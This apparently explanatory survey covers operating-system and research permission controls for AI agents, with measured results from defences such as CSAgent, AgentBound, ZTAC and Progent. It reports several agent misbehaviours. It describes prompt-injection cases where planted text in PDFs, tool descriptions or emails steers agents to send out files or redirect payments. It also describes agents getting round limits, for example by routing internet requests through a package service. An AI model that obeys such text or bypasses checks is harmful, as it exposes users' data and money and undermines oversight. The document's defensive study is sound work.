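An agent with access to two apps can also do things the user didn't expect when allowing either one. Google released a feature on 19 November 2026 that lets its Gemini assistant operate Mac apps, local files and browsers. *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports that users choose which apps Gemini may use and that it asks for confirmation before sensitive operations. But Gemini can read login codes displayed in a messaging app, and one of those codes could complete a login in the browser.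 Malicious text in one app can also lead to actions in another. If the user lets an agent control Mail and a browser, instructions in a supplier's PDF could cause it to upload the other invoices through a web form, using only permitted apps. Choosing "Always allow" makes this worse, because the permission carries over to later tasks.

### Repeated prompts and exempt assistants

Apple's beta also lets users set an app to ask every time it needs access. In the article of 5 October, Tsai quotes the journalist Ben Lovejoy, who recalls that Apple at one point made Mac users confirm screen-recording permissions every week and after every restart, and urges the company not to repeat this. A weekly prompt appears regardless of what the app is doing, so approving it shows only that the user is still willing to click.

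Developers who leave agents to work alone have a stronger complaint. Peter Steinberger, quoted in Tsai's post about the override setting, wanted fewer alerts so that agents could use a Mac without "constant babysitting". His system had no data to protect, but he still couldn't leave an agent to build apps unattended. His complaint is fair because the risk depends on what the agent can reach, and macOS shows the same prompts on an empty machine as on one with ten years of correspondence. Early testers also disliked a new menu bar indicator that appears while one app controls another. According to Pogorelec, several reported that they couldn't dismiss it, even for window managers they had approved long ago, although a workaround soon circulated.

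Viticci writes that Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, has capabilities on the level of Full Disk Access but follows a different permission flow and doesn't appear on the Full Disk Access page. He nonetheless thinks the new controls could help other companies' agents, since people who distrust Meta or OpenAI can now confine those companies' apps to a few folders. An operating system maker can reasonably trust its own code, but that is a weaker reason to exempt an agent from these controls, because Siri also reads messages and web pages written by strangers, which can mislead a model regardless of who built it.

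Employers also have a claim to decide on permissions. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, makers of workplace monitoring software (conventional programs, not AI agents) complained that macOS 27 no longer let a company's administrators give such software the Accessibility permission without allowing the employee to refuse. An Apple engineer replied that Apple wanted the user to be in control. One developer also found a fault in an early beta that is relevant to any system where permissions can be withdrawn. After a user turned the permission off and on again, the program's own test showed that it had access, but operations that needed the permission silently failed. In later testing, another developer found that turning it off and on worked properly.

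### Separate accounts for agents in Windows 11

Microsoft has gone further than Apple in making the agent a principal. Each agent in Windows 11 gets its own account, separate from the user's (Mills, 2026, *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access*). Windows 11 checks file access by account, so an agent with its own account no longer automatically gets access to the user's files. Microsoft doesn't let an agent have more permissions than the user who activated it, and the agent can have far fewer.

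The agent works in what Microsoft calls an Agent Workspace, a separate Windows session that runs alongside the user's. The agent has its own desktop there and can't disrupt the user's. Windows enforces policies in the workspace and logs what the agent does there. The features are experimental and off by default. Microsoft warns that turning them on brings risks, including prompt injection, which could lead an agent to send out data or install malware.

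An agent has no automatic access to six personal folders: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos. When it tries to open something there, Windows asks the user, who can allow access permanently, require the agent to ask on each interaction, or refuse. The answer applies only to that agent. However, users must allow or refuse all six folders together, so letting an agent open invoices in Documents also lets it open photographs in Pictures. Microsoft has indicated that it may offer finer choices later. Agents access parts of the system such as File Explorer and Settings through separate connectors, so a user can let an agent change settings without letting it see any personal files.

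Microsoft added folder consent in a December 2025 update, after criticism of its first design. Chen writes that agents originally had access to the folders by default and that Microsoft reversed this after a public backlash, while Mills writes that the earlier announcements had not specified how much access agents would have by default. Both agree that turning on the experimental features no longer gives agents access to the folders.

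Windows is better than the Mac at distinguishing the agent from the user, but its folder permissions are less precise. A log entry under the agent's account shows that the agent, not the user, opened a file, which Tsai can't find out on his Mac. But the Mac beta lets the user grant access to one folder at a time. A separate session also does little to stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Once the user has allowed the folders, an agent that follows a planted instruction to send out a contract is reading a permitted file from its own account in its own workspace. The log will record the access accurately but won't prevent the contract from being sent.

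### Published functions on iOS and Android

Phones started with stricter rules than computers. Android has always run every app under a separate user ID with private storage, an arrangement similar to Windows's agent accounts. On iOS, Moren points out, even an app with every available permission can't touch certain parts of the system, and an agent works with information the user has shared piece by piece. By contrast, he likens Full Disk Access on a Mac to giving the agent power of attorney.

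A phone assistant that can't open other apps' files needs another way to act in those apps. On Apple's systems, the main one is App Intents, a framework in which developers describe the operations their app offers, such as creating a reminder or sending a payment, and the information each one needs. Siri can then run those operations. Android 16 introduced a similar mechanism called AppFunctions, which lets an assistant with a dedicated permission discover and run functions that apps publish. Both resemble the tools that agents use through MCP. *Apple develops MCP integration for AI agents in iOS & macOS* (Milan, 2025) reported that Apple had begun preparing its systems to support MCP itself in beta versions of September 2025.

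Permission checks work much better on calls to published functions than on file accesses or clicks. A call includes the function's name and arguments, so software can detect that the assistant is trying to send a particular amount to a particular person. A click on a "Send" button gives the software far less information.

Whether the user has to confirm a function depends largely on the app that published it. In App Intents, the developer can have the code ask for confirmation and can require the phone to be unlocked before the operation runs. An app that publishes an AppFunction can also add its own confirmation step. So a banking app may ask before every transfer, while a carelessly written app lets an assistant delete an album without asking. In another Apple forum thread, *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked whether an intent could declare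 a level of risk that the system would respect, how Apple recommended keeping a model from taking irreversible actions by itself, and whether there was a supported record of what Siri AI had done in an app. The developer asked during a session about a different framework, and Apple's engineer referred them to the main forums without answering.

Leaving the decision to the app has an advantage, because the app's developers know which of its operations are hard to undo. But the app has no access to what the user asked the assistant to do, so a payment app can detect a $400 transfer to a stranger but can't check whether the user wanted it. An assistant can also avoid published functions if the user lets it read the screen and press buttons through Android's accessibility service, which creates the same problem as on the Mac.

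| | macOS 27.3 beta | Windows 11, experimental | Android | iOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The app, within the user's account | The agent, with its own account | The app, with its own user ID | The app; Siri acts as part of the system |
| Unit of grant | A protected folder, an app to control, or the whole machine | Six personal folders together; connectors separately | A type of data, or the right to run other apps' functions | A type of data or selected items; functions that apps publish |
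| Expiry | None, unless the user makes the app ask every time | None, or each interaction | After use for "Only this time"; unused apps lose sensitive permissions | None for most grants; one-time access for location |
| Confirmation | When granting; each access if the user chooses that | At the first attempt, or at each interaction | At first use of sensitive data; the target app decides for functions | At first use of protected data; the target app decides for functions |
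| Revocation | Per app, in System Settings | Per agent, in Settings | Per app and permission, in Settings | Per app and type of data, in Settings |

### What the operating system doesn't know about a task

Most of the grants in the table are one-time grants. Full Disk Access, the macOS beta's permission to read one folder or control one app, and permanent folder consent in Windows all last until someone turns them off. The folder and app permissions cover less than earlier grants did, but they last just as long. The operating system does check permission each time an agent opens a protected file, but, as on Android, it only looks up an earlier decision.

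The options to ask every time, by contrast, produce a new decision. They are still a poor substitute for a check that takes account of the task, because the question stays the same. Someone who told Windows at nine o'clock that an agent could use the six folders has no more information when the same prompt appears at ten. A better second answer would require a prompt that included something about what the agent is now trying to do, which the operating system usually doesn't know.

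To limit an agent's permissions to a single task, the operating system would need to know when the task begins and ends. An agent that totals invoices in the morning and plans a holiday in the afternoon runs as the same app or account throughout, so it keeps the morning's permissions in the afternoon. Windows could partly solve this by creating a new account for each task, instead of one for each agent, and deleting it when the task ends. The existing file permissions would then control which files each account could access. The user would have to set up access for every task, unless software could work out what access was needed from the request.

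The system would also need the task's scope, in this case 40 files and one accountant, and it would need to interpret operations well enough to compare them with that scope. This is easy for files but not for most other actions. When an agent sends email over an encrypted connection, the operating system can identify the server but not the message's recipient, and a click at some point on the screen could mean "Send" or "Cancel". Research systems that intercept an agent's operations try to recover some of this meaning. If an app's developers have published functions, those functions provide the meaning directly.

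Finally, it would need a record of what the agent has already read, which a rule like Meta's depends on. The operating system does not distinguish an email sent after the agent has opened a stranger's PDF from one sent before.

The agent's own description of the task might be enough to guard against accidental mistakes, but an agent that has followed a planted instruction may describe uploading every invoice as part of the user's task. The description therefore has to come from somewhere the model can't write to. File pickers already work this way. Selecting a file in a window drawn by the operating system grants the app access to that file but not to the rest of the folder. A similar window could let the user select the month's invoices and the accountant before the agent starts.

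Even then, the operating system could enforce only the part about files. The Mail app would have to enforce the part about the recipient, because no other software on the user's machine has that information. If the agent instead connects directly to the mailbox on the provider's server, using a credential the user has delegated to it, the laptop's folder and app limits don't apply, and the provider has to check the recipient.

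## Placing checks where every agent action must pass

An agent's outgoing email passes through several programs before it leaves the user's machine, and none of them has all the information needed to decide whether to allow it. For example, the software that runs the agent has the user's request, and the operating system has a reliable record of the files the agent opened. A permission system can put a check in any of these programs, but the check is useless if the agent can act without going through it.

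Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, which named least privilege, also set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to everything it protects. Engineers call the component that makes these checks a reference monitor. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act that bypasses the monitor. The agent here includes the model, the code that drives it and any process either of them starts.

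A rule in the prompt doesn't meet this standard, so the check has to run outside the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that such a rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, so the text can override it.

Developers can also overlook a path. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an incident in which agents under test had no direct internet connection but could use a shared service for downloading software packages. They got that service to make internet requests for them. In *Governed MCP* (2026), the developer of an experimental operating system for agents withdrew an earlier claim to check all 123 paths by which an agent could act. In a new count, 43 of the 59 paths had checks.

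### What a check at each layer can know

Suppose the invoice agent has put the total in a spreadsheet and now sends the file to the accountant. The model produces a tool call containing the accountant's address and the file's name. The agent framework, the software that runs the model, passes the call to an MCP server, a program that offers the mail tool. The server runs as a process on the user's machine and may start other programs, such as one that compresses the file. It opens the spreadsheet and connects to the mail provider through the operating system, then sends the data over an encrypted connection.

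| Place of the check | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The user's request, earlier calls, the tool's name and arguments | What the tool does after it starts |
| MCP server | The call and the steps the tool will take | The user's request and calls to other servers |
| Boundary around the process, such as a container | The folders and internet addresses the tool tries to reach | What the tool does with those it may use |
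| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The purpose, and the recipient of an encrypted message |
| Network | The destination server and the amount of data; the content too, if the check comes before encryption | Local effects, such as a deleted file |

If the mail tool also secretly uploads the whole invoice folder, a check in the framework will allow the call, because the address and file name are correct. The operating system can detect the extra files and the extra connection. The framework can detect a misaddressed email, but the operating system can't, because it doesn't have the recipient's address. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) therefore rates checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, as the hardest to bypass, but recommends them only as a backstop for checks that have more context.

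In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often checks on tool calls miss rule violations. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects and had an agent produce 114 recordings of work that each broke one of them. In a third of the recordings, the agent broke the rule through an ordinary tool call. In the rest, the forbidden operation was inside a script or behind a file that looked harmless. Three checks on tool calls detected 34–40% of the violations, and almost none of those behind harmless-looking files. Their system, ActPlane, which checks operations in the kernel, detected 77%. It also wrongly stopped 18 of 76 recordings that followed the rules, compared with 24 to 28 for the other checks.

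Many rules still had to be made specific before the kernel could enforce them. Of 1,127 rules that software could check by observing the system, 74% depended on the project or the current task, often because they mentioned something like "the test suite" without giving the command. ActPlane has the agent make these rules precise. The agent can add limits this way, but it can't loosen any that were in force before it started. The checks slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a much heavier job, building the Linux kernel, by up to 8.4%.

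*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes combining the two kinds of check. A check on the tool call uses the request and the source of the input to work out which operations the tool should need. The system then installs the list of those operations in the kernel before the tool starts. For the accountant's email, the tool would start with permission to open one spreadsheet and contact one server, so a hidden upload to another site would fail.

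### Comparing each call with the request

Whether an operation is appropriate depends on the user's request. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system that takes this into account. Before an app reaches users, a language model reads its documentation or source code, lists its functions and predicts why a user might want each one. The model then writes conditions, which developers can review, for each combination of function and reason. For example, if the user wants to remove a particular file, the request must mention that file. If the user wants to clear out temporary files, each file removed must be in a temporary folder and old enough.

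When the user makes a request, a language model in the CSAgent service picks out the reasons that apply and any relevant details, such as a recipient. It does this while the agent plans, which saves time. Before each function runs, the agent framework queries the service, which compares the conditions with the current situation. If a condition fails, the service can ask the user or tell the agent what was wrong. For an agent that clicks on a screen, the service uses the click's position to find the button and the function behind it.

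Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent with agents that used programming interfaces, command lines and Android apps. They tested the programming-interface agents on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with built-in prompt injections. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 47% without protection. For the command-line and Android agents, they gave CSAgent requests paired with actions that didn't match them. It let through 0.1% of these pairs on the command line and 1.2% on Android.

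This protection reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed during AgentDojo attacks from 54% to 35%, mainly because the service treated email and web content that the tasks relied on as untrusted. The researchers ended a task as soon as a check failed, so the loss would be smaller in a system that asked the user what to do instead. CSAgent increased running time by an average of 6.83% across the three benchmarks, but the increase was 48% on AgentDojo and less than 5% on each of the other two.

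CSAgent runs as an operating-system service, but the operating system doesn't force the agent's actions through it. The framework has to request a check before calling each function, and Gong and colleagues assume that it does. A permitted command that runs a script can therefore have effects that the service never checks.

### Confining the tool

A container limits a tool whether or not the agent framework asks for permission. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to MCP servers, which usually run on the user's machine with all of the user's privileges. In AgentBound, each server comes with a manifest, a short file listing the general abilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user turns these into specific permissions by choosing a folder or approving an internet address. AgentBound then runs the unmodified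 server in a container that holds only the chosen folders and settings, with a firewall that blocks any address the user hasn't approved.

The specific permissions provide most of the protection. Among 296 popular servers, 83% needed network access and 74% needed to read files, so the general list alone would let many servers read the user's documents and send them over the network.

A language model can draft the manifests. Bühler and colleagues sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers. Seventeen accepted them, four rejected them, four were still discussing them and the rest didn't reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore based only on the 21 who accepted or rejected the drafts. Two of the researchers also wrote their own manifests for 48 servers, and the model's drafts agreed with theirs on 96.5% of the individual entries.

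To test the container, the researchers wrote a server that tried to steal a login key. The server succeeded without AgentBound. When they blocked only its network access, the server could read the key but not send it, and when they also restricted its file access, it couldn't read the key at all. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. AgentBound could stop eight of them completely and one in part. One of the eight was a maps server that secretly switched to a different internet address.

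The other five caused harm from inside the container. One was a server for telling the time. Its description included an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another account. After reading it, the agent would have made the transfer through a different, legitimate tool.

AgentBound added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup time and less than a millisecond to each operation after that. It can't contain a server that runs on another company's machines.

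### Checking what the browser sends

Browser agents work by clicking, typing and opening pages. Clicks are ambiguous, and rules about these actions are easy to get around. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped an agent from going directly to the website Hacker News, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

CeLLMate checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website to get a page or perform an action. Adding a login key to a GitLab account produces a recognizable request to a particular address, whatever steps the agent takes to do it. CeLLMate relies on the website's developers to publish an "agent sitemap", which lists these requests and gives each one a name, such as PlaceOrder. The developers or another trusted party also supply ready-made policies, such as a limit on the price of an order.

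When the user sets a task, a language model selects the websites and the smallest set of policies that the task needs. It fills in details such as a $50 limit, and the user confirms the result. The model sees only the user's request and the published policies, so a malicious web page can't influence its choice. A browser extension then intercepts every HTTP request and either allows it, refuses it or checks a value before deciding. In a test with 209 tasks on shopping, travel and programming sites, three models each chose exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time in every category.

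Meng and colleagues tested the extension on the assumption that an attacker had already taken over the agent. They activated the policies for two ordinary GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one, and ran 12 scripts that attempted attacks such as deleting projects and stealing access tokens. CeLLMate blocked all 12, but every script needed an action the policies didn't allow. An attacker who could achieve their goal by posting a comment would have succeeded, because ceLLMate doesn't check the contents of permitted comments.

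A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without the extension and 14.9 to 16.0 seconds with it, depending on the length of the sitemap. That is 7.25–15% longer, though an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The extension doesn't cover WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates. It also depends on cooperation from websites. The researchers had to write the GitLab sitemap themselves, and any action missing from a sitemap gets no additional protection.

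### When a name comes to refer to another file

A check can approve an action on one file, and the action can then use a different file if the link in the request changes after the check. Suppose a folder contains `latest.xlsx`, a link to October's spreadsheet. The agent asks to send `latest.xlsx` to the accountant, and the check follows the link to October's file and allows the request. Before the mail program opens the file, a scheduled job points the link to November's unfinished spreadsheet. The mail program follows the link again and sends November's figures. No attack was involved, and the name in the approval still matches the name in the call.

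Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. To close it, the system has to tie its decision to the file itself. When it checks the request, it follows the link and records the number the file system uses to identify the actual file. When it opens the file to send it, it compares the numbers and refuses if they differ. A program can edit a file without changing its number, so a decision about sending a document should also cover a fingerprint of its contents.

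Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, applied this approach to coding agents on the Mac. In his system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), the agent runs in a sandbox where it can't read the project's files, start programs or connect to the network. It has to ask a separate program, the broker, to do these things. The broker confirms which agent sent the request, follows any links to find the actual file, and only then applies the policy. If `config.txt` is a link to a file of passwords, the broker treats the request as one for the passwords. It checks the file's identity again when opening it. Any program the broker starts for the agent runs in its own sandbox, with the same file rules or stricter ones.

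If the policy requires approval, the reviewer sees the actual file instead of the name the agent used. The approval works once, expires after ten minutes and applies only to that agent, those arguments and that file. Commey cites a 2026 disclosure about six commercial coding assistants that wrote through a link in a project to a file in the user's home folder, while their approval dialogs showed only the link's name.

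Commey ran 74 scripted attacks, including versions of ten publicly disclosed incidents. A simple list of allowed tools let 66 succeed. Adding a sandbox for commands, similar to those in commercial agents, reduced this to 56. ZTAC blocked 58 attacks, held 14 for a reviewer and let two succeed. Both sent a disguised secret to an address that the policy allowed.

Commey's test without a sandbox shows the value of complete mediation. When Commey removed the sandbox around the agent but kept the broker, ten more attacks succeeded because the agent could read files and open connections without going through the broker.

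ZTAC added about 4 milliseconds to a simple request, and running a short Python program took 26 milliseconds instead of 8. Unfinished work was a bigger problem than these delays. The agent completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven longer jobs, partly because ZTAC doesn't let programs start other programs, which many build tools need to do. Commey tested only one small project with his own attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how often ZTAC would interfere with work on a large project.

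ZTAC was designed to address this problem, yet Commey found eight flaws in it while building it, and seven came from confusing a name with the object it referred to. In one, a reviewer approved saving a set of code changes that contained a typo correction. The agent then added a backdoor to the set and used the same approval to save it. ZTAC now ties such an approval to the exact changes waiting to be saved.

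Agents that check something themselves before acting have a similar weakness. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies this with a benchmark of 66 tasks. Rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and merging separate tool calls into one reduced the vulnerability rate only from 12% to 8% when combined.

Web pages are harder to bind than files because they have no equivalent of a file number. To enforce a $50 limit, ceLLMate may have to read the total from the shopping page. If the agent changes a quantity and places the order before the page updates, ceLLMate checks the old total. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk by slowing the agent down until the page has updated, but they say that a full solution requires support from the website.

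Tools can also change after approval. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) requires a tool's definition at every call to be identical to the one the user approved. This would detect a server that behaved well at first and later added malicious instructions to the tool's description.

### Losing a limit between systems

A permission often changes form on its way from the user to the program that enforces it. The user's sentence becomes a structured policy, then perhaps a credential, and finally a check in someone else's service. Zhou and Zhang give a condition for doing this safely:

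α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

*P* is the policy the user approved, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. *E*(*M*(*P*)) is the set of all effects those credentials and checks would allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition requires the approved policy to permit every effect the implementation allows.

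Suppose the user tells the agent, "Mail this summary to Alice." The structured policy correctly records the summary and the recipient, so ⟦*P*⟧ contains one effect, sending that summary to Alice. But the mail service offers only a general permission to send mail, and the system issues a credential for that permission. The credential also allows the agent to send the summary to Bob, or to send Bob every file it can read. Neither effect is in ⟦*P*⟧, so the condition fails even if the agent only ever writes to Alice, because the condition concerns what the agent could do.

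The mail service can't detect the problem by checking the credential more carefully, because the credential is valid and doesn't mention Alice. The system has to pass the user's limits to the service or enforce them before the request arrives. CSAgent could compare the recipient with the user's request before the call. AgentBound can express the instruction only as permission to contact the mail provider, which doesn't mention Alice either.

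An implementation that blocks everything would satisfy the condition, so the condition tests safety, not usefulness. The result also depends on the accuracy of α, which requires an accurate account of what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang suggest that tools come with "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool may send, who may receive it and what the tool may change. If a mail tool starts copying messages to an analytics company, its name and arguments can stay the same, and comparing definitions would reveal no difference. An up-to-date contract would list the new recipient, so the system could check whether the user's original permission still covers the tool.

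## Deciding calls by rule and handling requests for more access

A check that the agent can't avoid still needs criteria for deciding each call, and written rules are the simplest option. Software that applies them reaches the same answer every time, however persuasive the text in the agent's context window is. But the rules have to suit the current task, and the agent will sometimes need access that they don't allow.

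### Running three calls through a small policy

A rule can depend on the tool, its arguments, the object those arguments refer to, and what the agent has already done. This policy for the invoice task uses all four:

```
emails_sent = 0

forbid any tool     when the file is in "Payroll"
allow  read_file    when the file is in "Invoices"
                    and its date is in this month
allow  send_email   when the only recipient is the accountant
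                    and there is no attachment
                    and emails_sent == 0
block everything else and return the reason

before an allowed send_email runs: emails_sent = emails_sent + 1
```

Suppose the agent calls `read_file("Invoices/latest.pdf")`, and `latest.pdf` is a link to a salary list in the Payroll folder. The check follows the link first, as Commey's broker does, so the forbid rule matches and the call fails.

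The agent then calls `send_email` with the accountant's address, the total and no attachment. No forbid rule applies and all the conditions for sending email hold, so the message goes out. The call would have failed if it had included a second recipient.

The mail server is slow to confirm, so the agent tries to send the same message again. The check blocks the second attempt because `emails_sent` is now 1. If the first message never arrived, this is a false block, and someone has to find out what happened to the first message.

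The policy doesn't examine the email's body, and an allowed read returns the whole invoice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also limiting how much of a tool's output reaches the model, for instance by removing sensitive fields.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, authorize each call. In such a framework, the policy above would be reduced to "the agent may use `read_file` and `send_email`".

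### Writing rules for one task

Users are unlikely to write a policy by hand for every small task, such as adding up invoices. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rules and ordinary software apply them. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, a range or a text pattern. Forbid rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. By default, it then returns a message that explains the refusal and suggests trying other tools or arguments, but it can instead stop the agent or ask the user.

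Progent's rules change as the task proceeds, but their conditions don't refer to earlier calls. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". The model writes the first policy from the request and the list of tools, allowing only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the account and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the account name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which might mislead the model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding.

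Progent compares each proposed policy *P′* with the current policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If it finds one, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. The rule for forwarding the inbox would be an expansion, as were the rules for reading mail and posting to Slack.

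This prevents permissions from expanding silently, but narrowing them can still do harm. Before the agent looked up the account name, the approved rule let it post to anyone on Slack. A malicious search result could have led the model to narrow the rule to an attacker's account, and Progent would have accepted the change because the old rule already allowed posts to that account. The protection depends on how tightly the approver limits each expansion.

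Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both as the agent and to write the rules. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many of the users' tasks either way. On ASB, another collection of attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Progent also helped models that resist attacks better, such as Claude Sonnet 4, whose AgentDojo rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

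These tests approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates show that the model usually wrote sensible rules. Keeping the first policy unchanged for the whole task already reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that reviewing them would take little effort. However, the agent in the AgentDojo tests had blanket permission to use harmless read-only tools, and it would probably have needed more expansions without that permission.

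Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that steered the agent toward a different, legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs, and a booking agent needs permission to book hotels.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use the user's request only to reduce access. They start with the fixed policy for an app's connection to a service, which may allow reading, exporting and deleting because different jobs need them. For each request, the server issues an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the kinds of action the user asked for, the objects involved and the largest permitted effect. The server derives the certificate from the user's own message. Attachments, web pages and the agent's memory can inform the agent's plan but can't add anything to the certificate.

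The server then hides the tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks each call to the rest. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the certificate covers creating one entry for that amount, so a call with 2350 fails. If the user asks the agent to "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the agent starts with a certificate for reading and gets one for deleting only after the user approves a record.

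A mistaken certificate can't let the agent do anything the fixed policy forbids, as long as every call goes through the server. Keeping the agent within the user's request is harder, because the certificate must also be accurate and the server must correctly predict what each call will do.

The tests show how much these extra conditions matter. Zhu and Wang ran 176 synthetic tasks through their system without a language model. With certificates they had written themselves, the system never offered an unnecessary high-risk tool or accepted a call beyond the request. Without certificates, it did one or the other in every attack or mismatch task, but it executed nothing unsafe because it saved risky changes as drafts for review. In 306 trials with real models, it again completed no unsafe action, but it accepted a draft that went beyond the user's request in 9–27% of the attack and mismatch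 tasks. The researchers then wrote rules to correct the certificates' limits and re-scored the recorded trials. This eliminated the excessive drafts but also a substantial amount of useful work.

A smaller test had 12 tasks, seven of which were attacks or ambiguous. When hiding tools was the only protection, two of those seven ended in an unsafe action because the agent could still misuse a tool it needed. Checking each call stopped all seven.

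### Attaching permissions to objects

A rule about `send_email` doesn't cover a second mail tool, or an agent that opens the mailbox in a browser. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to an app's objects instead of to tools. The app arranges its objects in a tree. For example, a calendar might have years that contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as "June 2026, read", and covers everything below that place.

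A function supplied by the app's developers determines which permissions each call needs, and AC4A allows the call if the user has granted them all. For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to places in the tree. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts dark boxes over the parts the agent may not use. The same June permission therefore works for both a calendar tool and the calendar's website.

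Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June 2026, the agent could see that month but couldn't open July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights, but needed further permissions to book one and to read the credit card. They triggered the forbidden requests deliberately, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism works but don't measure how often it lets forbidden requests through or blocks permitted ones.

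AC4A relies on the app's description of itself. If the function lists only January as the access a call needs, but the call reads until mid-February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. On a web page, any part that the configuration file doesn't mention stays visible. AC4A also can't directly express a condition such as a purchase below $200. Its permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent that receives write access to move one event can later delete another event on the same day.

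Some services already publish something like a permission tree. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets an app use someone's account without their password, and list which operations each OAuth permission allows. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these lists to find the smallest set of permissions an agent's plan needs. This takes some searching because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can each be authorized by more than one permission, so choosing the narrowest permission for each call separately may not give the smallest set.

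MiniScope solves this as an optimization problem. For each permission *v*, let *x*(*v*) be 1 if the agent receives it and 0 if it doesn't:

minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*(*v*)

subject to Σ *x*(*v*) ≥ 1 for every call, adding up only the permissions that cover that call

MiniScope assigns each permission a penalty equal to the number of operations it allows. When the agent needs a permission it doesn't have, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow it once, for the session or always. It keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks every call before forwarding it to the service.

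Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and compared MiniScope's choices with those of language models. The commercial models, all from 2025, chose the smallest set of permissions in 70–83% of cases, and two open-weight models did so in 20–34%. MiniScope increased running time by 1–6%. It also identified excessive access in existing products. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail, although the interface described the connector as read-only.

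The researchers did not measure how often attacks succeeded. MiniScope would detect a planted instruction that made the agent ask for permission to delete mail. But it doesn't check recipients, so if the agent had permission to send mail, MiniScope would not detect a message to the wrong person.

Counting operations is also a poor measure of what a permission exposes. Google's permission to read only public events allows more operations than its permission to read events in general, so MiniScope ranks the public one as broader. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses a cost model to settle choices the hierarchy leaves open, and that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Suppose an agent needs to read invoices in one folder, and the storage service offers one permission to read every file and another to read and change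 files in that folder. Either would be enough, and neither contains the other. MiniScope would choose the permission to read every file because it allows fewer operations, but many users would prefer the one limited to a single folder.

### Negotiating for more access

In 2000, before AI agents existed, Winsborough, Seamons and Jones proposed automated trust negotiation, a way for two programs to agree on access when the parties don't know each other. Each party has credentials, which are statements about it signed by someone else, and may be unwilling to show them to a stranger. Suppose a customer's software asks a shop for a student discount, and the shop asks for a student card. The software will show the card only to members of a privacy scheme, so it asks the shop for proof of membership. The shop sends its membership certificate, the software sends the card, and the customer gets the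 discount.

Under an eager strategy, a party sends each credential as soon as the other side has met the conditions for it, which is quick but discloses more than necessary. Under a more cautious strategy, the parties first exchange only requests, and disclose credentials once they know the negotiation can succeed.

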